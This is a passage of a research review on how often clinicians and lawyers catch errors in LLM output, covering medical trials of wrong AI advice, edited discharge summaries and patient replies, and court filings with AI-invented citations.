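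The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half. They rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, or 16%, including 26 decisions that they failed to record before a time limit. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they accepted far more of the good. They also gave the wrong recommendations lower trust ratings, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Apparently a participant could doubt a recommendation and still accept it.

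This happened even though the participants had good reason to be suspicious. After each case they learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they lost points for accepting a wrong one. But diagnosing from a short description is not a nurse's usual job, and participants could only accept or reject the recommendation, whereas a nurse on a ward could ask a doctor.

### Experience and presentation

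Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a sharp difference between junior and senior trainees. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half of the estimates each resident saw were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

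The ten junior residents recommended the right next step 77% of the time with good estimates and 45% of the time with wrong ones. For cancers, where a wrong estimate made the patient look safer than she was, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten senior residents, all of whom had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging, barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3% overall.

An older study of 27 radiologists is less reassuring about licensed experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave the radiologists real mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Experience helped in both studies, but it gave much less protection in this one.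 Perhaps a mammogram leaves more room for doubt than a tidy written report. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which may also have made the readers too trusting.

The format of an LLM's answer also affects how often clinicians reject wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases with scans. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time if they saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the wrong one at the top of the list 63% to 80% of the time.

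These figures come from very few errors. Of the 20 cases, GPT-4 got five wrong in the plain format and four with step-by-step reasoning. In the list format, its first diagnosis was wrong in seven. The errors were not all in the same cases, and the extra ones in the list format may have been more convincing. The radiologists also did not record an answer before they saw GPT-4's, so some may have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

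A 2025 study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found that lists of possible diagnoses from an LLM improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased outputs removed much of that improvement.

There is less evidence about pharmacists. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested them with an LLM on 91 prescribing errors. Pharmacists with the LLM performed best, with 61% accuracy. On errors that could cause serious harm, they were one and a half times as accurate as pharmacists alone. But the researchers planted errors only in the prescriptions, not in the LLM's advice, so the study provides little evidence about whether pharmacists would reject wrong advice.

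### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) used records from routine care to study 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of the staff are clinical officers, non-physicians licensed to diagnose and prescribe. They could press a button in the patient's electronic record to get feedback from GPT-4o. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations, which took place from July to September 2024.

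The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 cases, or 7.8%. It considered 37 of these a major safety concern. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine. As far as the panel could tell from the records, clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48.

So clinicians did not act on 42% of the harmful advice. Some probably recognised that it was harmful, but others may just have ignored it. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the LLM in 62% of all 1,469 consultations, so they were, if anything, more likely to act on harmful advice than on the LLM's output in general. The harmful advice may have come up in more complicated cases, where the notes needed more changes anyway, but these figures show no sign that clinicians filtered it out.

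Harmful advice from the LLM got past the clinician in 67 consultations, but follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result. In 118 consultations, the LLM reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's own notes.

The same group then ran a randomised trial in these clinics with a newer version of the tool, which checks the notes automatically and displays a red alert for a critical concern. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, had experts review 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. The experts rated 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Since nearly all of the advice was sound, most of the unjustified decisions were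 presumably failures to follow good advice, which may be a more common problem in these clinics than accepting bad advice.

### Errors are much more common in experiments

Clinicians in the experiments met wrong advice far more often than the Kenyan staff did.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | Planted |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed-advice group | 50% | Planted |
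| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 50% | Planted |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 20% to 35% | The LLM's own |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | The LLM's own |
| Kenyan clinics, routine use | 7.8% | The LLM's own |

The last row counts potentially harmful recommendations and the others count wrong answers, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain fully. Newer models have not closed the gap. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, used ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases.

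The high error rate exaggerates the effect on average accuracy. If wrong advice lowers a physician's reasoning score by 28 points, as estimated above, her average falls by 14 points when half the advice is wrong, but by only about 2 when 7.8% is wrong. At the lower rate, far fewer patients get wrong advice, though those who do are no better off.

The high error rate in experiments probably also makes detection look better than it would be in practice. A doctor who has just seen the assistant make an obvious mistake has much more reason to check its next answer than one who has seen it get forty answers right in a row. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* cites long-standing research on automation which found that people who rely too heavily on a machine can stop monitoring it for errors.

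The evidence that a high error rate puts clinicians on guard is not very strong. Participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues learned after every case whether the advice had been right. Their trust fell over time in only one of the two sets of cases, and they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The physicians in the trials by Qazi and colleagues and by Chanda and colleagues got no feedback, so they may not have realised how often the advice was wrong, in which case the error rate would not have made them more cautious.

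Other differences could make errors easier to detect in practice. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, repeat an examination or wait for a blood test, and she knows that a mistake could harm the patient. But she may also have less time. The physicians in Pakistan had 12.5 minutes per written case, while the median consultation in the Kenyan trial took 11 minutes, including time spent with the patient.

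Researchers plant so many errors because studying rare ones takes a long time. In the trial in Pakistan, 22 physicians each saw three flawed cases, or 66 in total. At an error rate of 7.8%, each physician would have needed about 38 cases to see three flawed ones, which would take eight hours at the same pace.

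## Do clinicians correct the LLM drafts they sign?

The physicians in most of those experiments had to settle on an answer, usually a diagnosis, and some had recorded their own before they saw the LLM's. By contrast, a doctor who opens a drafted discharge summary hasn't written her own version, so she can compare the draft only with her memory and the patient's record. The draft may contain dozens of facts, and she has to decide which ones to check. It may well contain an error, since about a third of the notes in the audit of AI scribes had at least one.

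The nurses and physicians tested by Choudhury and colleagues also had to accept or reject each recommendation, whereas someone who edits a draft accepts by default every sentence she leaves unchanged, including any she skimmed.

Researchers can't calculate the two reliance rates for a draft because the doctor has no first answer on record. Many instead measure how much of the text she changes. This is easy to count, but a doctor can change a draft without correcting its errors.

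### Three minutes to edit a hospital summary

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied drafts at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They chose 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. For each one they had two versions of the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that tells what happened to the patient. The patient's own clinicians had written one version, and a tool in the hospital's record system had produced the other with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The comparison worked as follows:

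1. A resident, a doctor still in specialist training, spent ten minutes reading the patient's record without the discharge narrative.
2. The resident then had three minutes to improve each version, without knowing who or what had written it. The goal was a summary that was complete, concise, cohesive and free of "confabulations", meaning hallucinations and other false entries.
3. Two senior hospital doctors, who also had ten minutes with the record and did not know the source, compared the edited versions.

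Ten residents did the editing. Eight senior doctors did the rating, which produced 200 comparisons.

The residents changed 31.5% of the characters in the LLM's drafts and 44.8% in the physicians' drafts. After editing, the senior doctors rated the LLM versions as more complete and saw no significant difference in overall quality. But the edited LLM versions kept more fabricated content. The senior doctors judged that the physician's version had fewer false statements in 52 of 200 comparisons and the LLM's version had fewer in 19, and they saw no difference in the other 129. Of the 52 differences, 43 were slight.

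The residents changed less of the LLM's text and left more false statements in it. We can't tell from the percentages whether they trusted it too much, because a small edit can fix a serious error. If a draft puts a stroke on the wrong side of the brain, changing "left" to "right" takes four character edits in a text of about 2,000 characters, or 0.2%, while cutting 40 words of accurate but unnecessary detail changes about 14%. The physicians' versions came from running notes that clinicians update during a patient's stay and are supposed to tidy up by discharge, so many of the edits to them may have been tidying.

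The ratings don't show that the residents caught a smaller share of the LLM's errors either. The senior doctors saw only the edited versions, so we don't know how many false statements each draft originally contained. If the LLM's drafts began with ten false statements and the physicians' with five, residents who caught 60% in both would leave four and two. The LLM's versions would be rated worse even though the residents had checked both equally well.

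The tool's design makes this fairly plausible. Its models could not process a whole hospital record at once, so it worked from summaries of summaries, and Small and colleagues say that this often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can process much longer records, so the drafts doctors sign today may start with fewer errors of this kind. That doesn't tell us whether doctors catch a larger share of the errors that remain.

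The three-minute limit probably also left more errors in the summaries. At 240 words a minute, a resident would need about 70 seconds to read a typical LLM draft of 282 words, leaving less than two minutes to check and edit it. Small and colleagues accept that their limits may have increased the number of errors missed. In their commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) add that the residents did not know the patients. A doctor who had looked after a man all week would know without opening the record that he never had surgery. Subramanian and Rosner also think some time pressure was appropriate, because doctors on a ward will have it too.

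The time limit was the same for both versions, so it alone can't explain why the LLM's came out worse. It could explain the difference if the LLM's errors took longer to find, perhaps because a false statement is less noticeable in a smooth paragraph than in a messy note, but the study didn't test this. Small and colleagues call their result the first evidence that LLM drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The "may" seems necessary, and the claim fair with it, because the differences were small and the two senior doctors who rated the same pair often disagreed about the exact score.

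### What Stanford's doctors noticed

The doctors in a later study did know their patients. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, published in May 2026, describes a ten-week trial of MedAgentBrief, a tool that Stanford researchers built to draft the hospital-course section of discharge summaries. The trial ran from August to October 2025 on a 24-bed unit with 11 doctors. Each night the tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a draft for every patient from the doctors' notes. The doctors received the drafts by email in the morning and could ignore them. They used some of the AI's text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

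The physicians also gave feedback on 100 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They then rated how much harm each draft could do if nobody edited it:

| Possible harm from the unedited draft | Drafts |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Mild, but unlikely | 9 |
| Mild, and likely or extremely likely | 2 |
| Moderate, and likely | 1 |

(Stanford's article says that 21 drafts could have caused mild harm, but that would bring the total to 110. The correct number is 11.)

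The draft with the moderate rating said that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral antibiotics to prevent an infection related to a different condition. A reader could easily have thought that the original infection still needed treatment. The physician who knew the patient noticed the omission, but independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk, so even a known error can be hard to grade.

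These are good results for the tool, but they don't show how well the physicians reviewed its drafts. Physicians can report only the errors they notice, so their feedback, like the approval rate for Caddy's answers, can't show how many they missed. The harm ratings have the same problem, because a physician who misses a dangerous omission will rate the draft as harmless. A physician who skimmed every draft would therefore report few errors and little harm.

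The 100 drafts weren't a random sample either. The physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't. If they tended to reject the worst drafts, the feedback makes the tool look better than it was. On the other hand, physicians may have been more willing to fill in a form when they had a complaint.

To estimate how many errors are missed, a hospital could have a second doctor check the same drafts without seeing the first doctor's report. Suppose the first doctor finds omissions in 25 drafts and the second finds them in 30, including 15 that the first also found. The first doctor caught half of the second's 30, which suggests that she catches about half of all drafts with omissions, so there are about 50 in total. The two doctors found 40 between them, so about 10 got past both. The true number is probably higher, because the two doctors will tend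 to miss the same difficult ones.

The physicians clearly overestimated how much time MedAgentBrief saved them. They thought it saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed three minutes at best. Of the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five became faster and two slower. The researchers suggest that revising a draft felt like less work than writing one. Since the physicians misjudged their own time by this much, it seems unwise to rely on their impression of how carefully they checked the drafts.

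### Replies to patients' messages

Hospitals also use LLMs to draft replies to patients' messages in online portals. Clinicians can edit the draft or write their own reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In the live pilots that reported a rate, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one pilot, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. A larger review of patient messaging, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covered 35 studies of AI drafts and similarly found low use, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings.

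Low use offers some protection, since a doctor who discards a draft is less likely to pass on its errors. Hu and colleagues describe a simulation in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. The doctors' replies were more alike when they started from a draft, so the draft may have shaped the answer even after they edited it. One of the researchers warned in a release from Mass General Brigham, which ran the simulation, that clinicians who rely more on LLMs could miss harmful errors.

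Clinicians can also edit one part of a draft more than another. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a 2024 study, prints some drafts beside the replies that physicians sent. In one example, the physician kept the first paragraph word for word and added details about the patient to the second.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, for 16 weeks in 2024. When clinicians opened a message, they saw GPT-4's draft beside it and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. They could not send the draft straight away. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but by the researchers' main measure they kept at least a tenth of its text in only 227, about a quarter of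 all replies.

| How the reply was written | Replies | Seconds before starting | Seconds writing | Total seconds | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 | 34 |
| From the draft, keeping under 10% | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 | 37 |
| From the draft, keeping 10% or more | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 | 54 |

(The times and lengths are medians, so the parts don't add up to the totals.)

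Clinicians who kept some of the draft took longer to start writing but then wrote faster, so their total time was about the same as with a blank page. They took an extra 19 seconds to start, a little more than it takes to read a 53-word draft once. They may have done some checking while they edited, but these times are too short for much of a search through the patient's record.

The number of discarded drafts is uncertain because two measures of overlap disagree. The 302 replies that kept under 10% of the draft by the first measure shared a median of 58% of their words with it by the second. Short messages on the same subject will share many common words anyway, so neither measure is strong evidence of whether the advice changed.

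One of the hospital's own examples shows how hard it is to tell whether an edit corrects an error. A patient who had recently had norovirus asked about a stool test. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, and the doctor's reply said four weeks after the virus. She may have been correcting an error or just being cautious. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the overall pattern of use as a sign of safety, but they compared the text and the time and did not check the sent replies for mistakes.

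A 2026 study from Dartmouth, in the US, estimated how much editing a draft would need by comparing it with a clinician's reply to the same message (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*). Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says that the researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. According to the paper, these conversations paired patients' messages from 2020 to 2024 with replies that clinicians had written, not with LLM drafts they had edited, and the researchers used 144,000 of the pairs to train models.

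In one test, paid clinicians wrote careful replies to 300 messages, and three small LLMs drafted replies to the same messages. Another model compared the two sentence by sentence. When the LLMs had only basic instructions, their drafts covered 26% of what the clinicians had written, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in the clinicians' replies. To turn such a draft into her own reply, a clinician would have to delete nearly all of it and add most of what she wanted to say.

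But clinicians probably don't edit until the draft says exactly what they would have written. In Groningen, those who kept some of the draft sent replies about 60% longer than those who started from a blank page, so they may have left in sentences they wouldn't have written themselves. If so, the Dartmouth estimate of the work is too high, and the draft has more influence on what patients read. Nobody in the Dartmouth study edited a draft, so its warning that editing may take longer than writing is a prediction. The researchers plan to measure the time in future work.

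The comparison did find that the LLMs were poor at asking patients for more information, a flaw that a reviewer could easily miss. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require some adjustment in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. The AI's answer sounds reasonable, but a doctor who only corrected its wording would leave out the most important question.

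A draft that a doctor sends unchanged may have been right already. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch academic hospital, compared 292 LLM summaries with those physicians had written for the same patients. Two reviewers both trusted the LLM's summary in 85% of cases and the physician's in 96%. They rejected nine of the LLM's summaries, or 3%. If the hospital's doctors had signed all 292 unedited, most of the summaries would have satisfied these reviewers. The share of unedited drafts is therefore a poor measure of oversight, as it was for the Money Advice Trust's letters.

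### What professionals say about their own checking

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, about how much they check AI output. Between January and March 2026, they invited 315 people and received 145 questionnaires. Of the 126 respondents analysed, 56 used generative AI at least once a week for clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries. Almost nine in ten of these 56 used ChatGPT, and just over half were residents.

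The regular users said they checked an average of 70% of the outputs line by line before putting them in the record, and 64% had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. If they catch 90% of the errors in the outputs they check and none in the rest, they would catch 63% of all errors. The true share could be higher, because they may check riskier documents carefully and skim the routine ones. It could also be lower, because people may overstate how much they check and can read every line of a fluent summary without noticing that a diagnosis is missing.

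Users who trusted the AI's accuracy more tended to check less, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). Those who had found a serious error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who hadn't. Stoiacovici and colleagues think that bad experiences may make people more careful. But people who check more also find more errors, so their checking could explain why they had found a serious one. Some of the 20 users who had never found a serious error may have missed one.

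The survey covers one hospital, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. But respondents have little reason to exaggerate how often they skip a check, so the true share of outputs they check line by line is more likely below 70% than above it.

### Recognising an LLM's writing is a different skill

In *The detectability paradox*, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026) gave nine medical experts, four of them certified physicians, 100 medical reports each in English and French and asked which ones an LLM had written. People had written half of them, and the LLM Phi-4 had written the rest using facts from human reports. The experts identified the source correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier the researchers trained for the task was right 98% of the time. The researchers conclude that human oversight alone is no longer a reliable safeguard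 against AI errors.

That conclusion may be true, but this experiment doesn't support it. In that test, the experts had to identify the author, not find mistakes. Suppose an LLM's report gives the wrong dose of a drug. An expert who correctly says that an LLM wrote it but misses the error would score better than one who thinks a person wrote it but notices the error, even though only the second protects the patient. Also, a doctor who signs a draft from her own hospital's tool already knows where it came from.

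The result is more useful for judging the NYU study, where Small and colleagues worried that their senior doctors might have recognised the LLM's style and marked it down. If doctors are nearly as bad at recognising LLM writing in hospital summaries as they were in these reports, this bias probably doesn't explain much of the difference in fabricated content. The comparison is rough, because the reports came from a different model and were more polished than ordinary hospital notes.

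Knowing whether an LLM wrote a note matters to someone who reads it later and wasn't there when it was written. A hospital could use a classifier to find notes that probably came from an LLM and audit a sample. But the classifier works from patterns of wording, so it would flag accurate LLM notes as readily as false ones. A doctor would still have to compare each sampled note with what happened to the patient.

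## What is known about lawyers, insurance agents and financial advisers?

A legal brief is much easier to audit than a doctor's signed note, which can't be checked without finding out what happened to the patient. Anyone can look up the cases a brief cites, and opposing counsel has a good reason to do so, so there is a large public record of AI errors that lawyers let into their filings. This record contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't show what share of errors lawyers catch. The experiments with law students don't show this either. There is even less evidence about insurance agents, financial advisers and accountants.

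### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the AI Hallucination Cases database in 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party relied on material an AI had made up, usually fake citations. An opponent's accusation is not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, which he describes as a judgment call. Many of the cases ended with only a warning. In one, the judge refused to penalise anyone for citing a nonexistent case because the error was inadvertent and came from relying on Bloomberg Law, a research service.

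The database held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Lawyers account for a minority of them. Most of the decisions worldwide involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out. The best breakdown covers only the US and comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, which counted the entries on October 12:

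| Who relied on the made-up material | US entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as expert witnesses and judges | About 20 | 1% |

The entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026. Only 116 of the 587 led to a professional sanction. The decisions seldom name the AI tool. Among the 117 that do, about half mention ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

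The number of new cases has started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had only 117 by late November, but the quarter was little more than half over, and some decisions probably reach the database late. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered". He has built a citation checker, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play the problem down.

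Liu and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that hallucinated filings were growing steadily and that the problem was not correcting itself. The later figures count against that, at least for errors that courts write about, but they don't show that lawyers have become more careful. The number of errors left after review can fall because assistants make fewer errors, because lawyers use them less or because lawyers catch more. The database also depends on judges noticing errors and mentioning them in decisions. Charlotin thinks the tools improved, and if he is right, lawyers could be checking no better than before.

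### Why it can't give a detection rate

The database holds only errors that a lawyer missed and somebody else found. It leaves out fake cases that lawyers find and delete from their own drafts, and errors that nobody ever notices, because neither leaves a public trace.

Suppose others eventually notice half of the faulty filings that US lawyers submit. The 587 entries would then imply 1,174 faulty filings. If lawyers had also corrected 1,174 faulty drafts before filing them, their detection rate would be 50%. If they had corrected 100,000, it would be almost 99%, but the database would still have the same 587 entries.

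Nobody knows how many court filings involve AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes an early estimate by Stanford researchers. They looked for signs of AI writing in civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, and found them in more than a third. The estimate relies on AI-detection software, which struggles with legal boilerplate. It covers only two counties, both near Silicon Valley, and doesn't measure how many of these lawsuits contain errors. Still, if the true share is anywhere near a third, AI-assisted filings must vastly outnumber the cases in the database, and most of them either contain no invented authority or contain one that nobody has reported.

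Lawyers' own accounts can't supply the missing evidence. Garner, who writes a column on legal language for the ABA Journal, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers now check their citations. Firms also have little reason to publicise a change of habits prompted by an embarrassment.

Most entries in the database also involve the errors that are easiest to prove. Of 50 consecutive entries from January 2026, 47 involved at least one fabrication, usually an invented case. Seventeen involved a real source that the filing misdescribed, but none involved only misdescription. Misdescribed cases take longer to spot, so courts have probably missed many more of them than invented ones.

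Invented cases can get through a court without anyone establishing that they are fake. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a judge warned a man who was representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin's software later found at least two.

Lawyers made citation errors before LLMs existed. Liu and colleagues found several when they ran their AI citation checker on older briefs filed in state supreme courts. Counting every bad citation as a failure to oversee AI would therefore overstate the problem a little, though wholly invented cases used to be rare.

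### Small firms and large ones

Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to find out which lawyers get caught. She is a researcher at Stanford, and she analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to October 2025. In 56% of them, the suspect filing came from the plaintiff's side. Some cases involved more than one firm, so there were 129 firms and government offices in total:

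| Number of lawyers | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 100 | 4 | 3% |
| More than 100 | 7 | 5% |
| Government offices | 2 | 2% |

We can't tell from the list whether lawyers in small firms check less carefully. They may, since a lawyer who works alone has no colleague to look over her brief, and Pfefferkorn describes how little time and support many of them have. But she also notes that small and solo practices dominate the profession, so they would make up much of the list even if they checked as well as everyone else. Large firms may also do more of their work outside court, where nobody publishes the errors. A fair comparison would need the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size, which nobody has.

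The analysis shows that large firms can also miss LLM errors. Two of the firms, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, have more than 1,000 lawyers each.

Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts criticised one of them in four cases within 30 days. He may not have changed his habits after the first criticism, or he may have submitted some of the filings before it, since the cases were so close together.

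### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

The most striking failure at a large firm involved Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers. On April 9, 2026, it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. According to Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors*, the motion contained invented and misquoted authorities. Nine days after the filing, Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring practice, wrote to the judge to apologise and attached a list of dozens of corrections to the motion and related documents.

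Several people could have stopped the errors.

The firm's office manual requires lawyers to check every AI-generated citation independently before anything leaves the firm. In mandatory training, the firm tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich wrote that these protocols were not followed. His letter did not name the AI program, according to Carrier Management (2026).

The firm has a separate policy on reviewing legal citations, whatever their origin. According to the letter published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), whoever did that review missed both the AI's inventions and other errors that seem to have been at least partly human. The fluency of the AI's writing is therefore probably not the main explanation. It seems more likely that the reviewer rushed the check or did only part of it, which would be understandable for an emergency motion, though the published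 part of the letter doesn't give a reason.

Dietderich, a senior lawyer, took personal responsibility for the motion under the court's equivalent of Rule 11. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Restructuring lawyers work with that statute constantly, so if expertise alone were enough to catch an error, they should have caught this one. But a partner checking a motion's argument may assume that someone more junior has already compared the quotations with the source. If the junior lawyer is also relying on the partner, both can miss the error.

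Opposing counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner found the problems and raised them. Dietderich phoned to thank the lawyers.

The firm's own safeguards failed together. A check outside the firm's control worked, but a private memo to the liquidators would not have received that check.

One motion isn't enough to judge how well the firm reviews its work in general, since it may have caught many other fake citations before filing. The firm rechecked all its filings in the Prince case and reported no other AI errors, only minor clerical ones. This is somewhat reassuring, although the firm was auditing itself.

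### The lawyer who got the brief at the last minute

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a November 2026 order from a federal court in Delaware. A magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken rules of professional conduct over a 2025 brief that contained AI-generated authorities, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the court who works alongside colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the filing at the last minute, which would have left him little time to review it, but he took responsibility for its errors, and the judge did not fine him.

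The two sanctioned attorneys presumably had the brief longest, so they had the best chance to look up its authorities. Local counsel was the last person who could have stopped it before it reached the court. The other side could have objected afterwards, but Law360 credits the discovery to the court. If that account is complete, the errors got past three lawyers on one side and at least one on the other.

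Local counsel's lack of time is a better excuse for missing a misdescribed case than for missing an invented one. Suppose the brief cited 11 cases, the average in the ChatGPT drafts that Liu and colleagues tested. Looking each one up might take a minute, so he could have checked whether they all existed in 11 minutes. If reading a case to see whether it supports the argument takes 20 minutes, reading all 11 would take nearly four hours. A lawyer who receives a brief an hour before the deadline has time only for the shorter check, but it would have exposed any case that didn't exist.

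The judge didn't accept it as a full excuse and still found that local counsel had broken the rules. Sparing him the fine may weaken the incentive for local counsel to check, but it also rewards owning up. Other courts have done the same. Vaquill quotes a February 2026 decision in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

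A Pennsylvania case from January 2026 ended in much the same way. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), a company's main law firm hired a local lawyer because it needed someone admitted to that court, and he and the lead attorney then filed memoranda with several false citations. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026), which apparently describes the same ruling, reports that the judge fined one attorney $4,000 over eight fake citations from a leading legal research tool. Local counsel seems to have escaped the fine here too, but the judge ordered both lawyers to send the ruling to various interested parties.

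### Experiments with law students

Court records can't show how often lawyers catch errors, but an experiment could, because researchers would know which errors each lawyer had seen. The experiments so far have mostly tested law students, and they measured outcomes other than the detection rate.

The most relevant is Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, first released in 2025. The researchers gave 127 upper-level law students six realistic assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. The students worked under three conditions:

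- without AI;
- with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation;
- with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model that had no legal database.

Both tools made the students faster on five of the six assignments and improved the quality of their work on four. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), the work improved mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed.

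Students' finished work contained 3 hallucinations in total when they used Vincent AI and 11 when they used o1-preview. The rate with Vincent AI was about the same as with no AI, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). If every student finished all six assignments and the researchers split them evenly, each condition had about 250 assignments, so at most about one in 23 of those done with o1-preview contained a hallucination.

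These are good results for the finished work, but they aren't detection rates. The eleven hallucinations could be what was left after students removed 100 others, a detection rate of 90%, or they could be all that o1-preview produced, in which case students caught none. The totals also don't show why Vincent AI did better. It may have made fewer errors, or its links to sources may have helped students find them.

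Two older experiments also focused on the work itself. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) studied how machine assistance affected the efficiency of 206 law students.

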